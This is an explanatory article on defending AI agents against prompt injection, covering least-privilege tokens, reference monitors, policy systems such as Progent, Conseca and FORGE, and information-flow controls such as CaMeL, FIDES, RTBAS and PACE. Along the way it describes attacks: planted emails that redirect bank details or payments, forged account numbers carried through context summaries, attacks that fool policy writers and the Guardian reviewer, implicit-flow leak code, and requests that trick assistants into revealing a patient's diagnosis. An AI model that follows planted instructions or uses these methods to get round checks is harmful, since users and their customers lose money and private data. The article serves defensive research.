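There is a reasonable case that companies don't need a new kind of check for agents. An agent is an application acting for a user, and companies have managed such applications for years. They can give each one its own identity, limited permissions and short-lived tokens, and revoke its access centrally. Aaron Parecki of Okta says in the Model Context Protocol announcement that the new extension will "turn identity into a centralized governance plane". Okta has an interest in this view because it sells identity software, but Luo and colleagues' work supports part of it, since known OAuth practice fixes the flaws they found.

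Employees also have valid credentials that they could misuse. Companies accept this risk, and nobody expects a database to detect an employee's intent.

For their riskiest transactions, such as large payments or changes of bank details, many companies require a second person to approve the action, even when they are certain of the first person's identity. An agent's actions need this check at least as much as a clerk's, because an agent can treat a stranger's email as an instruction and act on it within seconds. The Model Context Protocol guidance also lists relying on a token's scopes without further authorisation logic on the server as a common mistake.

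Narrow permissions are still a good place to start. Suppose the database has 5,000 customers with 20 fields each. A token for editing any customer record lets a hijacked assistant change 100,000 fields. A token for the hotel chain's record lets it change 20, and a token for the renewal note lets it change one. If an assistant only adds notes, the narrowest token would stop the planted change without any need to judge intent.

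This stops working when the account manager actually wants to update the bank details. The assistant then needs permission to edit that field, and the database will accept the attacker's number as readily as the real one. Asking the account manager to confirm may not help, because they don't know the hotel chain's new account number. Somebody has to find out where the number came from, or phone the hotel chain.

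## Checking each tool call against a policy

Narrow tokens help, but each request needs different permissions, and issuing a new token for every request is impractical. Software can instead compare each tool call with rules for the current task and block any that the task doesn't need.

### A checkpoint between the model and its tools

Security engineers call a component that does this a reference monitor. The idea dates from 1972, and Narisetty and colleagues use its three original requirements as a checklist for agent defences. The monitor must check every action, be protected from tampering by the program it supervises, and be small enough to verify.

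For an agent, the monitor sits between the model and the tools. The model can still generate any tool call, including one that an attacker requested in an email, but the call reaches the tool only if the monitor passes it on. The monitor applies the same rules to every call, whatever text led the model to make it, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

Checking every action is difficult because agents often have several routes to the outside world. A monitor placed in front of an agent's MCP servers misses tools built into the agent. An agent that can run commands on the computer that stores the policy could tamper with it, so the policy has to be somewhere the agent can't write. The third requirement, that the monitor be verifiable, is a reason not to use a language model as the monitor. Engineers can review a short program that compares a tool call's arguments with rules, but they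 can't verify how a model will respond to every possible email.

The account manager's assistant runs on the provider's servers, so the provider would have to run the monitor. The company could put its own monitor in front of the customer database, but that monitor would check only database calls and wouldn't have the account manager's request unless the provider passed it on.

### A policy for the hotel chain

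Suppose the account manager asks the assistant to update the renewal note, reply to the hotel chain and, if the contract allows it, credit the chain's account with up to $200. A policy for this request could look like this:

| Tool | When the monitor allows the call | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Search mail, read contract | Always | |
| Update record | The customer is the hotel chain and the field is the renewal note | Block |
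| Send email | The recipient is the hotel chain's address in the database | Block |
| Issue credit | The customer is the hotel chain and the amount is at most $200 | Ask the account manager |
| Any other tool | Never | Block |

The model generates a call to update a record, with the hotel chain as the customer, "renewal note" as the field and "wants to renew for two years" as the text. The monitor finds the rule for that tool and checks its two conditions. Both hold, so the note goes to the database.

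Then the model follows the planted text in the email and generates a second call. The tool and the customer are the same, but the field is "bank account", so the second condition fails. The monitor blocks the call and returns an error message, and the model can carry on with the account manager's request.

This is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. OAuth scopes apply it to a token that may be used for many tasks, while the policy applies it to each call. The policy still allows some harm because it doesn't restrict the text of the renewal note. If the email led the model to write falsely that the hotel chain had already paid, the monitor would allow it.

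### How Progent writes and updates its rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes such rules automatically and enforces them. Each rule names a tool and allows or forbids it under certain conditions, which can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a regular expression. The rule also specifies whether the system responds to a blocked call by ending the run, asking the user or returning an error message to the model. Progent checks the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers.

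Writing rules by hand for every request would often take longer than doing the task. Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside text. A company can add fixed rules that take priority, so a ban on changing bank details would still apply regardless of what the model writes.

The first policy may be too narrow, because some tasks depend on what the agent reads. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy only allows the agent to search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the agent also needs permission to read mail and send messages. When the agent later learns the user's Slack name, the policy can restrict messages to that name.

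To handle this, a model decides after each tool call whether the policy might need to change. It makes that decision without the tool's result, but if the answer is yes, it reads the result and proposes new rules. An attacker's text can influence the model at this point. Progent therefore passes the proposal to an SMT solver, a program that answers logical questions about formulas. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

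A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. Lowering the credit limit from $200 to $100 passes this test. Raising it to $500 fails because it would allow a $300 credit, so the change needs approval. The user can review such expansions personally or set Progent to approve or reject them all.

The solver compares permissions but doesn't check whom a change helps. If the first policy lets the assistant email anyone, an update that restricts it to the attacker's address counts as a narrowing and takes effect without approval. The attacker gains no new permission, but the assistant can no longer email the right person.

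### Progent's results on AgentDojo

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack, travel booking, and office work with email, calendars and files. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's instructions in the results of tool calls. The benchmark measures how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

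With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues had set Progent to approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The result is more impressive because it didn't depend on a careful user, but this setting also meant that the solver's check had no effect, so the 1.0 percent measures how well GPT-4o writes rules.

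When GPT-4o wrote Progent's first policy and never changed it, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. But the researchers assumed the reviewer would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject an attacker's address, so that result shows what an attentive user could achieve. They also left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent doesn't try to stop attacks of that kind.

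As Nasr and colleagues showed, a low attack success rate on fixed attacks is weak evidence by itself that a defence works. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including text that told the policy writer to allow the attacker's tools. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly.

### An independent test on a smaller model

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer. They did not help make Progent, but they build security tools on the same principle. Their adaptive attack used one hand-written template, which presented the harmful action as a necessary, already authorised step so that the policy writer would allow it. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three settings and ran everything three times.

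| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office tasks are no test of Progent, because every attack there failed even without a defence. In the other two settings, Progent cut the average success rate of the standard attack from about 39 to 6 percent.

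The adaptive result is harder to interpret. Attackers who adapt to a defence should do at least as well as those who don't, so the lower mean suggests a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues think the gentler wording was less persuasive to the agent itself. On the banking tasks, the adaptive attack did better than the standard one. They describe the 1.8-point increase as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3). Three runs are too few to tell whether the increase is real. The team didn't try computer-optimised attacks, or attacks that use only the calls a policy already allows.

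In this test, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The small model may have written poor rules, since Shi and colleagues saw little loss in task completion with GPT-4o.

### Who writes the policy

Conseca, a Google prototype described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), also has a model write a policy for each request. But that model receives only trusted information, such as the request and known email addresses, and no tool results. For a request to answer urgent work emails, it wrote a policy that banned deletion and allowed emails only from the user to company addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line.

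In a test with 20 tasks, the agent completed 12 on average with Conseca and 14 without any policy. When the researchers planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws, Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. But Conseca can't reliably write policies for actions that depend on what an email contains. If the account manager asked the assistant to do whatever the hotel chain wanted, Conseca would have to write a policy without the details of the hotel chain's request.

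*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system whose policy is fixed before the agent starts. The rules are in Datalog, a logical language from database research. People write them directly, or a model translates them from English and people validate the translation. The rules can refer to earlier events, so a company could stop a coding agent from publishing its work until a security scan has covered every recent edit.

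| System | Who writes the rules | Can a tool result change the rules? | Does a model judge each call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each request; people can add fixed rules | Yes, but new permissions need approval | No |
| Conseca | A model, for each request | No | No |
| FORGE | People, or a model whose translation people validate | No | Only if a rule uses a classifier |

FORGE's results on AgentDojo show a clearer trade-off than Progent's. With GPT-4o as the agent, FORGE's main policy reduced the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. Most of the remaining successes were calls that FORGE had blocked but AgentDojo still counted, because it sometimes treats an attempt as a success. The rest were misleading final answers, which FORGE didn't check. The two systems' scores aren't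 directly comparable, since attacks on GPT-4o without a defence succeeded 39.9 percent of the time in one paper and 25.2 percent in the other.

Strict rules don't always reduce useful work. When Palumbo and colleagues turned a simulated airline's policies into FORGE rules for customer service agents, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. When FORGE blocked a call, it returned the reason, and the agent could often correct its mistake. The checks themselves typically took less than a millisecond.

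### Harmful calls that the rules allow

A monitor can stop a harmful call only if the call breaks a rule. Wang and colleagues tested this with tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. With an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the monitor Progent stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent switch to an unauthorised tool. It made no significant difference when the attacker changed a detail that the agent had to copy into a permitted call, such as an account number. It also failed against false information that led the agent to the wrong decision. Progent was also too strict, as the agent completed fewer than 30 percent of its legitimate tasks.

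In an example from *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), a user asks an agent to email an account summary to the account's owner. An attacker has added a note to the customer record saying that such summaries now go to a different address, and the agent sends the summary there. A rule that lets the agent email any address wouldn't stop this, but one that restricts the recipient to the owner's address would, provided the policy writer gets that address from somewhere the attacker can't edit.

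Attacks in this benchmark succeeded against eight undefended models in 32 to 81 percent of scenarios. Dingeto and Leeney treat these figures as upper bounds because they used one of the models to select the scenarios. Two other types of attack succeeded at most 2 percent of the time, because the users set explicit limits such as "update ONLY the description". Such limits also make it easier to write a narrow policy.

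If the account manager does want to update the bank details, the policy could require the new number to match one the finance department has confirmed, but then the confirmation provides most of the protection.

### Mistakes by the policy writer

A model can write rules that don't match the request even when nobody is attacking it, and the monitor will then enforce those rules exactly as written. FORGE's translation step has the same weakness, because a model may leave out a condition when it translates English into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has a matching rule and that every rule has a basis in the text.

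*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may cause Progent's updates to relax its restrictions. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) observed this in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, where an update added permission to pay an account taken from an attacker's notice in 8 of 80 simulated sessions. They had set Progent to apply updates without confirmation. With the normal setting, the solver should have classed the new permission as an expansion and sent it for approval.

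### Human approval and drafts

Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that frequent confirmations tire users, who then grant more permissions than they should. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 percent of policy updates needed approval. At that rate, if a company's agents made 500 updates a day, its staff would still have 30 requests to review.

Approving a rule can also be harder than approving an action. If Progent prompts the account manager to decide whether the assistant may edit the bank account field, the manager may have to answer before seeing the new number. Wang and colleagues say it is an open question how far users are willing to intervene and whether they can write a good policy.

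The company can reduce the number of approval requests by sorting actions by how easily it can undo them. The assistant can write a renewal note without approval if the software keeps the old version. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest an "undo-log" that lets users review an agent's actions and reverse them where possible. They also expect developers to keep asking for confirmation before high-risk actions such as unlocking a door.

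For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, the agent can draft the action without having permission to execute it. A person checks the actual recipient, amount and text, and separate software then executes exactly that version. The agent must not be able to edit the draft after approval. Many people already use email assistants this way, letting them write replies but pressing "send" themselves.

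A change to a bank account number is easy to reverse until somebody pays money into the account, so it should probably be a draft too. The draft could show the old number, the new number and the email that supplied the new one, so the finance department can check them before approving the change. This takes longer than an automatic update, but companies rarely need to change a customer's bank details within seconds.

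A monitor can enforce the approval step. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, agents had to obtain approval before querying a US drug database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs when they had only written instructions. When the monitor, FORGE, checked for the approval, they made none, and their final answers were still all correct.

### When a summary replaces the user's words

A policy written from the user's request can go wrong in a long session because the software may not retain what the user said. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, many agents have a model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. In November 2026, Fei and colleagues studied how compaction affects permissions.

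In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the software inserted a summary of the earlier conversation as a user message. Progent writes its policy from the latest user message, so after a compaction it would treat the summary as the user's own words, including anything in it from an attacker's document.

Neither product includes Progent, so the researchers generated its policies separately. They also changed Progent to write a new policy for every request. With this change, the agent completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions, compared with 7 of 60 when the policy was fixed at the first request. Their results therefore apply to a more practical version of Progent than the one its makers' integrations use.

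In the main experiment, a user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and states a different account number, but contains no instructions. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91 percent). GPT-5.5 did so in 59 percent. Neither model allowed the payment when it wrote the policy from the user's own messages. An agent run under the policies based on summaries paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

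The newer models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting injected instructions. They flagged them in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. But a false account number in a notice looks just like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any software that has only the text to go on. Let p_L be the chance that it allows a call using a detail from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance for a forged record. Then

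p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between what the software reads in the two cases. It is 0 if the texts are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker can imitate the hotel chain's emails perfectly, the software has to accept forged bank details exactly as often as real ones, however good its model is.

The proposed solution gives the agent the summary and the policy writer only the user's original messages. Software attaches a cryptographic code to each message when it arrives, and later checks that the messages are unchanged, complete and in order. If the check fails, the policy allows no calls. Completeness matters because a missing message might be the one in which the user cancelled a payment.

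They tested this on 40 AgentDojo sessions with attacks. With the summary in the user's place, 7 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 9 tasks. With the new check, and the summary labelled as a tool result, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks. Without compaction it completed 27, so summarising still reduced the number of tasks completed.

In October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Guardian, the Codex reviewer that checks risky actions against what the user authorised. Guardian now treats summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues edited a stored summary to say, falsely, that the user had requested a payment. The older version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the newer version approved none. Labels alone are weaker if an agent can write to the files that store its session, because an attacker could make it insert a copy of an old user message.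 Such copies got past the researchers' own version of a label-based filter, but the cryptographic check rejected them.

The check has so far been tested only on replayed benchmark sessions. It also can't help when the user leaves a detail to a document, for example by asking the agent to pay whichever account a notice gives. The user's messages don't contain the account number, so the software would need some way to verify who wrote the notice.

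## Restricting actions by where the data came from

Information-flow control labels data with its source, carries the label through each step of processing, and checks it before the agent acts. For example, the software that fetches a notice can record its source, such as an outside email or the finance department's own files. The agent needs this record because the notice's wording can't show whether the account number in it is genuine.

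### How labels combine

The idea goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. A lattice here is a set of labels ordered from less to more restricted, in which any two labels have a least restricted label that covers both. Data may move only to a place with an equal or more restricted label.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. Integrity is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. Confidentiality is the set of people who may read it. When software combines two values x and y, the result is trusted only if both are trusted, and its permitted readers are those the two values share:

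readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the account manager asks the assistant to summarise the hotel chain's email and the renewal clause in its contract, and send the summary to finance.

| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Trusted | Account manager, finance |
| Hotel chain's email | Untrusted | Account manager, finance, hotel chain |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Account manager, finance |
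| Finance's address in the staff directory | Trusted | Everyone |
| An address given in the email | Untrusted | Account manager, finance, hotel chain |

A sensible rule for sending email has two conditions. The integrity condition is that the decision to send and the recipient's address must come from trusted sources, though the body needn't. The confidentiality condition is that every recipient must be allowed to read the body. If the assistant takes finance's address from the directory, the summary meets both conditions and can be sent.

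If an attacker plants a line in the email asking for all summaries to go to a "new accounts office", and the assistant uses the address given there, the integrity condition fails because that address is untrusted. The confidentiality condition also fails because the attacker isn't a permitted reader of the contract clause. The check uses only the labels, so rewording the planted line or encoding the summary in Base64 wouldn't change the result.

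The confidentiality condition wouldn't be enough by itself, because it limits where data can go but an injection could still make the assistant delete a file or change a record. The integrity condition blocks the planted change to the hotel chain's bank details, provided the rule for that field requires a trusted value.

### Separating planning from reading

This example treated the decision to send the summary as trusted. The same decision by an ordinary agent shouldn't be trusted, because its model has just read the hotel chain's email. Software can't reliably tell which words in the context window influenced a model's output, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. Under that assumption, everything the model generates after reading one untrusted email is also untrusted.

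Costa and colleagues tested label checks on an ordinary agent running GPT-4o on AgentDojo. With the checks on, no real attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 percent in banking and from 93.3 to 20 percent in Slack.

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The reading model receives the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reading model's answer under a name such as "summary1", and the planning model can pass that name to a tool without seeing the answer itself. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can still spoil the answer, for example by making it empty.

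This works well if the plan is the same whatever the emails contain. It works less well for a request such as "if anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar", because the planning model then needs information from the emails. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, can require the reading model to answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and pass only that answer to the planning model. A single bit is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can reasonably accept a yes or no even though it came from untrusted text.

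The attacker may still control that bit. The bits also add up if a program sends many such questions, and twenty are enough to identify a six-digit login code. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

### How CaMeL runs a plan

CaMeL, described by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the planning model write its plan as a program. For the account manager's request, the program might look like this:

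```
email   = find_email(sender="hotel chain")
clause  = find_clause(customer="hotel chain", topic="renewal")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these", email, clause)
address = staff_directory("finance")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

1. The planning model writes the program from the account manager's request and the list of tools. It hasn't seen the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a tool returns a value, the interpreter stores it with a label for its source and permitted readers.
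3. The third line calls the reading model. The interpreter gives the summary the combined label of the email and the clause.
4. Before the last line runs, the interpreter compares the labels of the address and the summary with the policy for sending email. If they don't satisfy it, the email doesn't go out.

If the fourth line had used the reading model to find an address in the email, the interpreter would have labelled the result untrusted and stopped at the last line.

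Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, so a request that costs one cent without CaMeL would cost nearly three with it.

In a later, less favourable test, Garby, Gordon and Sands (*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference from the earlier results. Many banking tasks involve reading a bill or a letter and carrying out the instructions in it, which is hard if no action may depend on untrusted text.

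### FIDES and the price of the checks

In FIDES, the planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance. The software hides a tool's result behind a name only if the result would make the conversation's label more restricted. The model can therefore see trusted parts of an email, such as the date, while the subject and body stay hidden. If it needs the hidden text, it can send a question to the reading model, or open the text, after which its later actions count as untrusted.

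The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o without an attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on | Steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
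| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |
| Mean | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no checks. Some of this loss is intended, because FIDES should refuse to schedule a payment when the instruction comes from a file, even if the file is legitimate. The rest occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden values or opened untrusted text it didn't need.

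A better model reduces that second kind of loss. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of travel tasks instead of 41 percent. When Costa and colleagues turned off the policy checks, FIDES with o1 did only 6.3 percent worse than an ordinary agent, so a good model could handle the hidden values fairly well. Current models are much stronger than o1 and would presumably do better, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

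Costa and colleagues counted no successful injections against an agent protected by FIDES's checks, compared with 152 against the undefended agent. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but they excluded these after reading the transcripts. Their exclusions across all the systems they tested included attacks that altered some text without changing the agent's actions.

### RTBAS asks the user

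*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single model and is designed to stop labels from spreading to steps where they don't matter. Before each step, a "screener" decides which parts of the conversation are relevant. The software combines the labels of those parts, then hides everything with a more restricted label from the model. If the hotel chain's email is irrelevant to the next step, the model doesn't see it, and its output can stay trusted.

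If the screener wrongly marks the email as irrelevant, the model can't read the planted instruction either. The mistake may spoil the task, but it doesn't give the attacker an unlabelled way to influence the model. Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners, a second language model and a small neural network. The network used attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affected the output.

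When a tool call fails the label check, RTBAS requires the user's confirmation to continue. In a separate test of 37 tasks involving private data, the language-model screener made unnecessary confirmation requests in about 8 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for a system that always requested confirmation. Fewer unnecessary requests would make approval less tiresome. But a user deciding whether a new account number is genuine could learn from the label only that the number came from outside.

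In tests by Zhong and colleagues using GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policy. Under attack, it completed less than 2 percent fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Without attacks, the loss was 10 percent with the language-model screener and 7.4 percent with the attention screener. In Slack, where many tasks involve reading a website and acting on it, RTBAS completed only 22 percent of tasks with one screener and 33 percent with the other. The tests skipped suspicious calls instead of asking a user to approve them, so RTBAS would complete more tasks if a user approved the legitimate ones.

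On the banking tasks, the version with a language-model screener used 5,852 tokens on average, up from 2,710. Time per task rose from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds, and the price rose from 1.5 to 3.2 cents.

### PACE lets the request override the label

PACE, a newer system (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), decides whether to allow a tool call immediately before the tool runs. It builds a graph of where each argument came from and checks whether untrusted or protected data can reach a harmful action. A separate check tests whether the user's request authorised that action, including its target, amount and expiry. This check resembles Progent, which restricts calls by rules derived from the request.

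In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the authority check can restore a call that the graph check blocked, so the assistant can use an outside email for something the user clearly asked for. As a result, the tested version lacks the formal guarantee that no untrusted data reaches a harmful action. Li and colleagues prove that guarantee for a stricter version, which they didn't test.

They also switched parts of PACE on and off and ran each version on the same cases, using a Qwen model. These results show what each check contributes:

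| Version | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Graph check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
| Complete PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. The graph check stopped the AgentDojo attacks by blocking most of the agent's work. The authority check also stopped them but left the agent far more useful, so PACE's good results mainly support checking what the user authorised and only weakly support restricting actions by origin.

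Li and colleagues report that PACE lowers the share of tasks completed by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks. On the subset in the table, it lowered that share by almost 10 points in AgentDojo and halved the number of completed tasks in AgentDyn.

Their comparisons with other defences also need checking. In their tests, CaMeL completed between 35 and 60 percent of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, and let through up to 36 percent of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with its design. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 99 to 100 percent of the time against the undefended GPT-5.6 Luna, although in other teams' tests similar attacks succeeded 25 to 40 percent of the time against the much older GPT-4o. One row of CaMeL's results repeats five consecutive figures from a different defence on a different benchmark, probably because of a copying error.

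Results were more encouraging in an adaptive test, where an automated attacker had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 goals. It achieved 21 of them without a defence and none with PACE. With only 30 goals, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11 percent. All 30 goals also lay outside what the user had authorised, so the test left out the roughly 40 percent of AgentDojo's pairings of user task and attacker goal that passed the authorisation check.

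The four systems pay for their protection in different ways:

| System | How it limits the spread of labels | When a check fails | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Writes the plan before reading anything untrusted | Blocks the call | About 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output |
| FIDES | Hides restricted data behind names | Blocks the call and tells the model | Extra model calls; no total given |
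| RTBAS | Removes irrelevant data before each step | Asks the user | About twice the tokens, time and price |
| PACE | Lets the user's authority override a block | Blocks the call, or repairs it by a set rule | None given |

### Who assigns the first label

All these systems depend on somebody labelling the data correctly when it enters. Costa and colleagues labelled a field in AgentDojo as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is reasonable for testing the mechanism, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. It would have to label every field an outsider can influence as untrusted, which would block more work.

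FIDES also treats the user's messages as trusted and public by default. If the account manager pastes the hotel chain's email into the chat, the planted instruction gains the account manager's authority. If they paste in a confidential contract clause, FIDES treats it as text that anyone may read. Zhong and colleagues saw the integrity problem in one of their tests, where text written by the user contained a possible injection and RTBAS didn't track it. An assistant could give pasted text a more restricted label, but it would have to recognise that the text was pasted.

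Tool descriptions raise the same difficulty. FIDES treats them as trustworthy, but a malicious MCP server can put instructions in them, and the planning model reads them before it makes a plan. Li and colleagues designed PACE partly for this case. It compiles permissions only from the user's authenticated request. On a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, they report attack success rates of at most 2.7 percent with PACE and up to 87 percent without a defence.

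Costa and colleagues warn that relabelling a document as trusted once an injection classifier has passed it can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who fooled the classifier would also get a trusted label.

### Labels that get lost

Data can lose its correct label when it passes through another tool. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send private data to its own user. If another tool reads sent messages and labels them all as public, the agent can get private data relabelled as public by sending it and reading it back. Every tool, including those from other companies, therefore has to preserve labels.

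Data can also lose its label when an agent saves it to long-term memory. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give the example of an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast in one session and copies it into a report three days later. If the software stored the forecast without its label, nothing in the later session shows that it was confidential. Their tool, NeuroTaint, uses an agent's logs to reconstruct how data moved between sessions. It also looks for paraphrased data and for outside text that changed which tool the agent called.

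On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 and FIDES 0.522. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint is designed to detect, and their version of FIDES mainly matches known paths from one tool to another. They say FIDES misses cases where a poisoned search result redirects the agent to a different tool. FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it should block this, because it treats any action a model chooses after reading untrusted text as untrusted.

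The comparison does show that coarse labels flag legitimate research reports as readily as stolen data if both go from a website to a file. NeuroTaint can tell some of these apart by comparing meanings. Because it does this after the agent has acted, it can help investigate a leak but can't prevent one.

### Secrets that escape through a program's choices

A program can reveal a secret without copying it anywhere. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL's tracking, based on an example that researchers have known since the 1970s. A program of this kind works as follows:

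```
flag = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: flag = False
if flag: rich = False
if rich: send_email("attacker", "rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the third line changes "flag", and the interpreter labels it secret because the change depended on the balance. The fourth line then does nothing, so "rich" keeps its value and its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the threshold, "rich" becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the attacker learns whether the balance is above the threshold.

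This is an implicit flow, in which the secret affects the path a program takes. CaMeL raises a label only on the branch that runs, so it misses the effect of the branch that doesn't run. This leak should be hard for an outsider to exploit, because CaMeL's planning model writes the program before reading any outside text.

Garby and colleagues found another leak in the code around the interpreter. If a check blocks a program, software outside the label tracking runs it again. Whether the check blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and the tracking doesn't limit the number of attempts.

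Costa and colleagues deliberately exclude implicit flows from FIDES's guarantee. They argue that preventing these flows would practically mean banning an agent from any publicly visible action after it reads a secret. For example, an assistant that had opened a confidential contract couldn't then send even an unrelated email.

The alternative is to build the agent in a language that tracks every step. Garby and colleagues designed one, called LLMBDA, and proved that it has a property called noninterference. For any two secrets s₁ and s₂, and any public output o,

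P(o | s₁) = P(o | s₂)

An observer who sees only public output therefore learns nothing about the secret from it. The theorem doesn't cover what someone can learn from whether the program finishes. It applies to every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, and a computer has checked the proof. The proof covers the software that calls the model, so careless code there can't undermine a sound design.

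The agent built in LLMBDA also weakens the objection that strict tracking makes agents useless. On the AgentDojo banking tasks, it did about as well as CaMeL running with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. But banking is only one of four settings in AgentDojo, and the proof doesn't show that a company's labels are right.

### Leaks without an injection

An outsider can also get secrets from an assistant by asking it for ordinary help. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied assistants that hold one person's private data and answer messages from others. In one of their attacks, the outsider creates a shared page that mixes true and invented facts about a patient and asks the assistant to clean it up. The assistant refuses to delete the true facts, which reveals the diagnosis even though the assistant never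 writes it.

In another attack, the attacker invites the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document, so the request looks like teamwork. In a third, the attacker makes the request in one channel and collects the answer in another. Shim and colleagues tried all three on an assistant whose prompt told it to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing anything. They extracted between 43.8 and 75.6 percent of the sensitive items, while the attacks the prompt's designers had prepared for extracted at most 3 percent. The assistant often skipped the consent procedure because it didn't recognise that anyone was asking for information.

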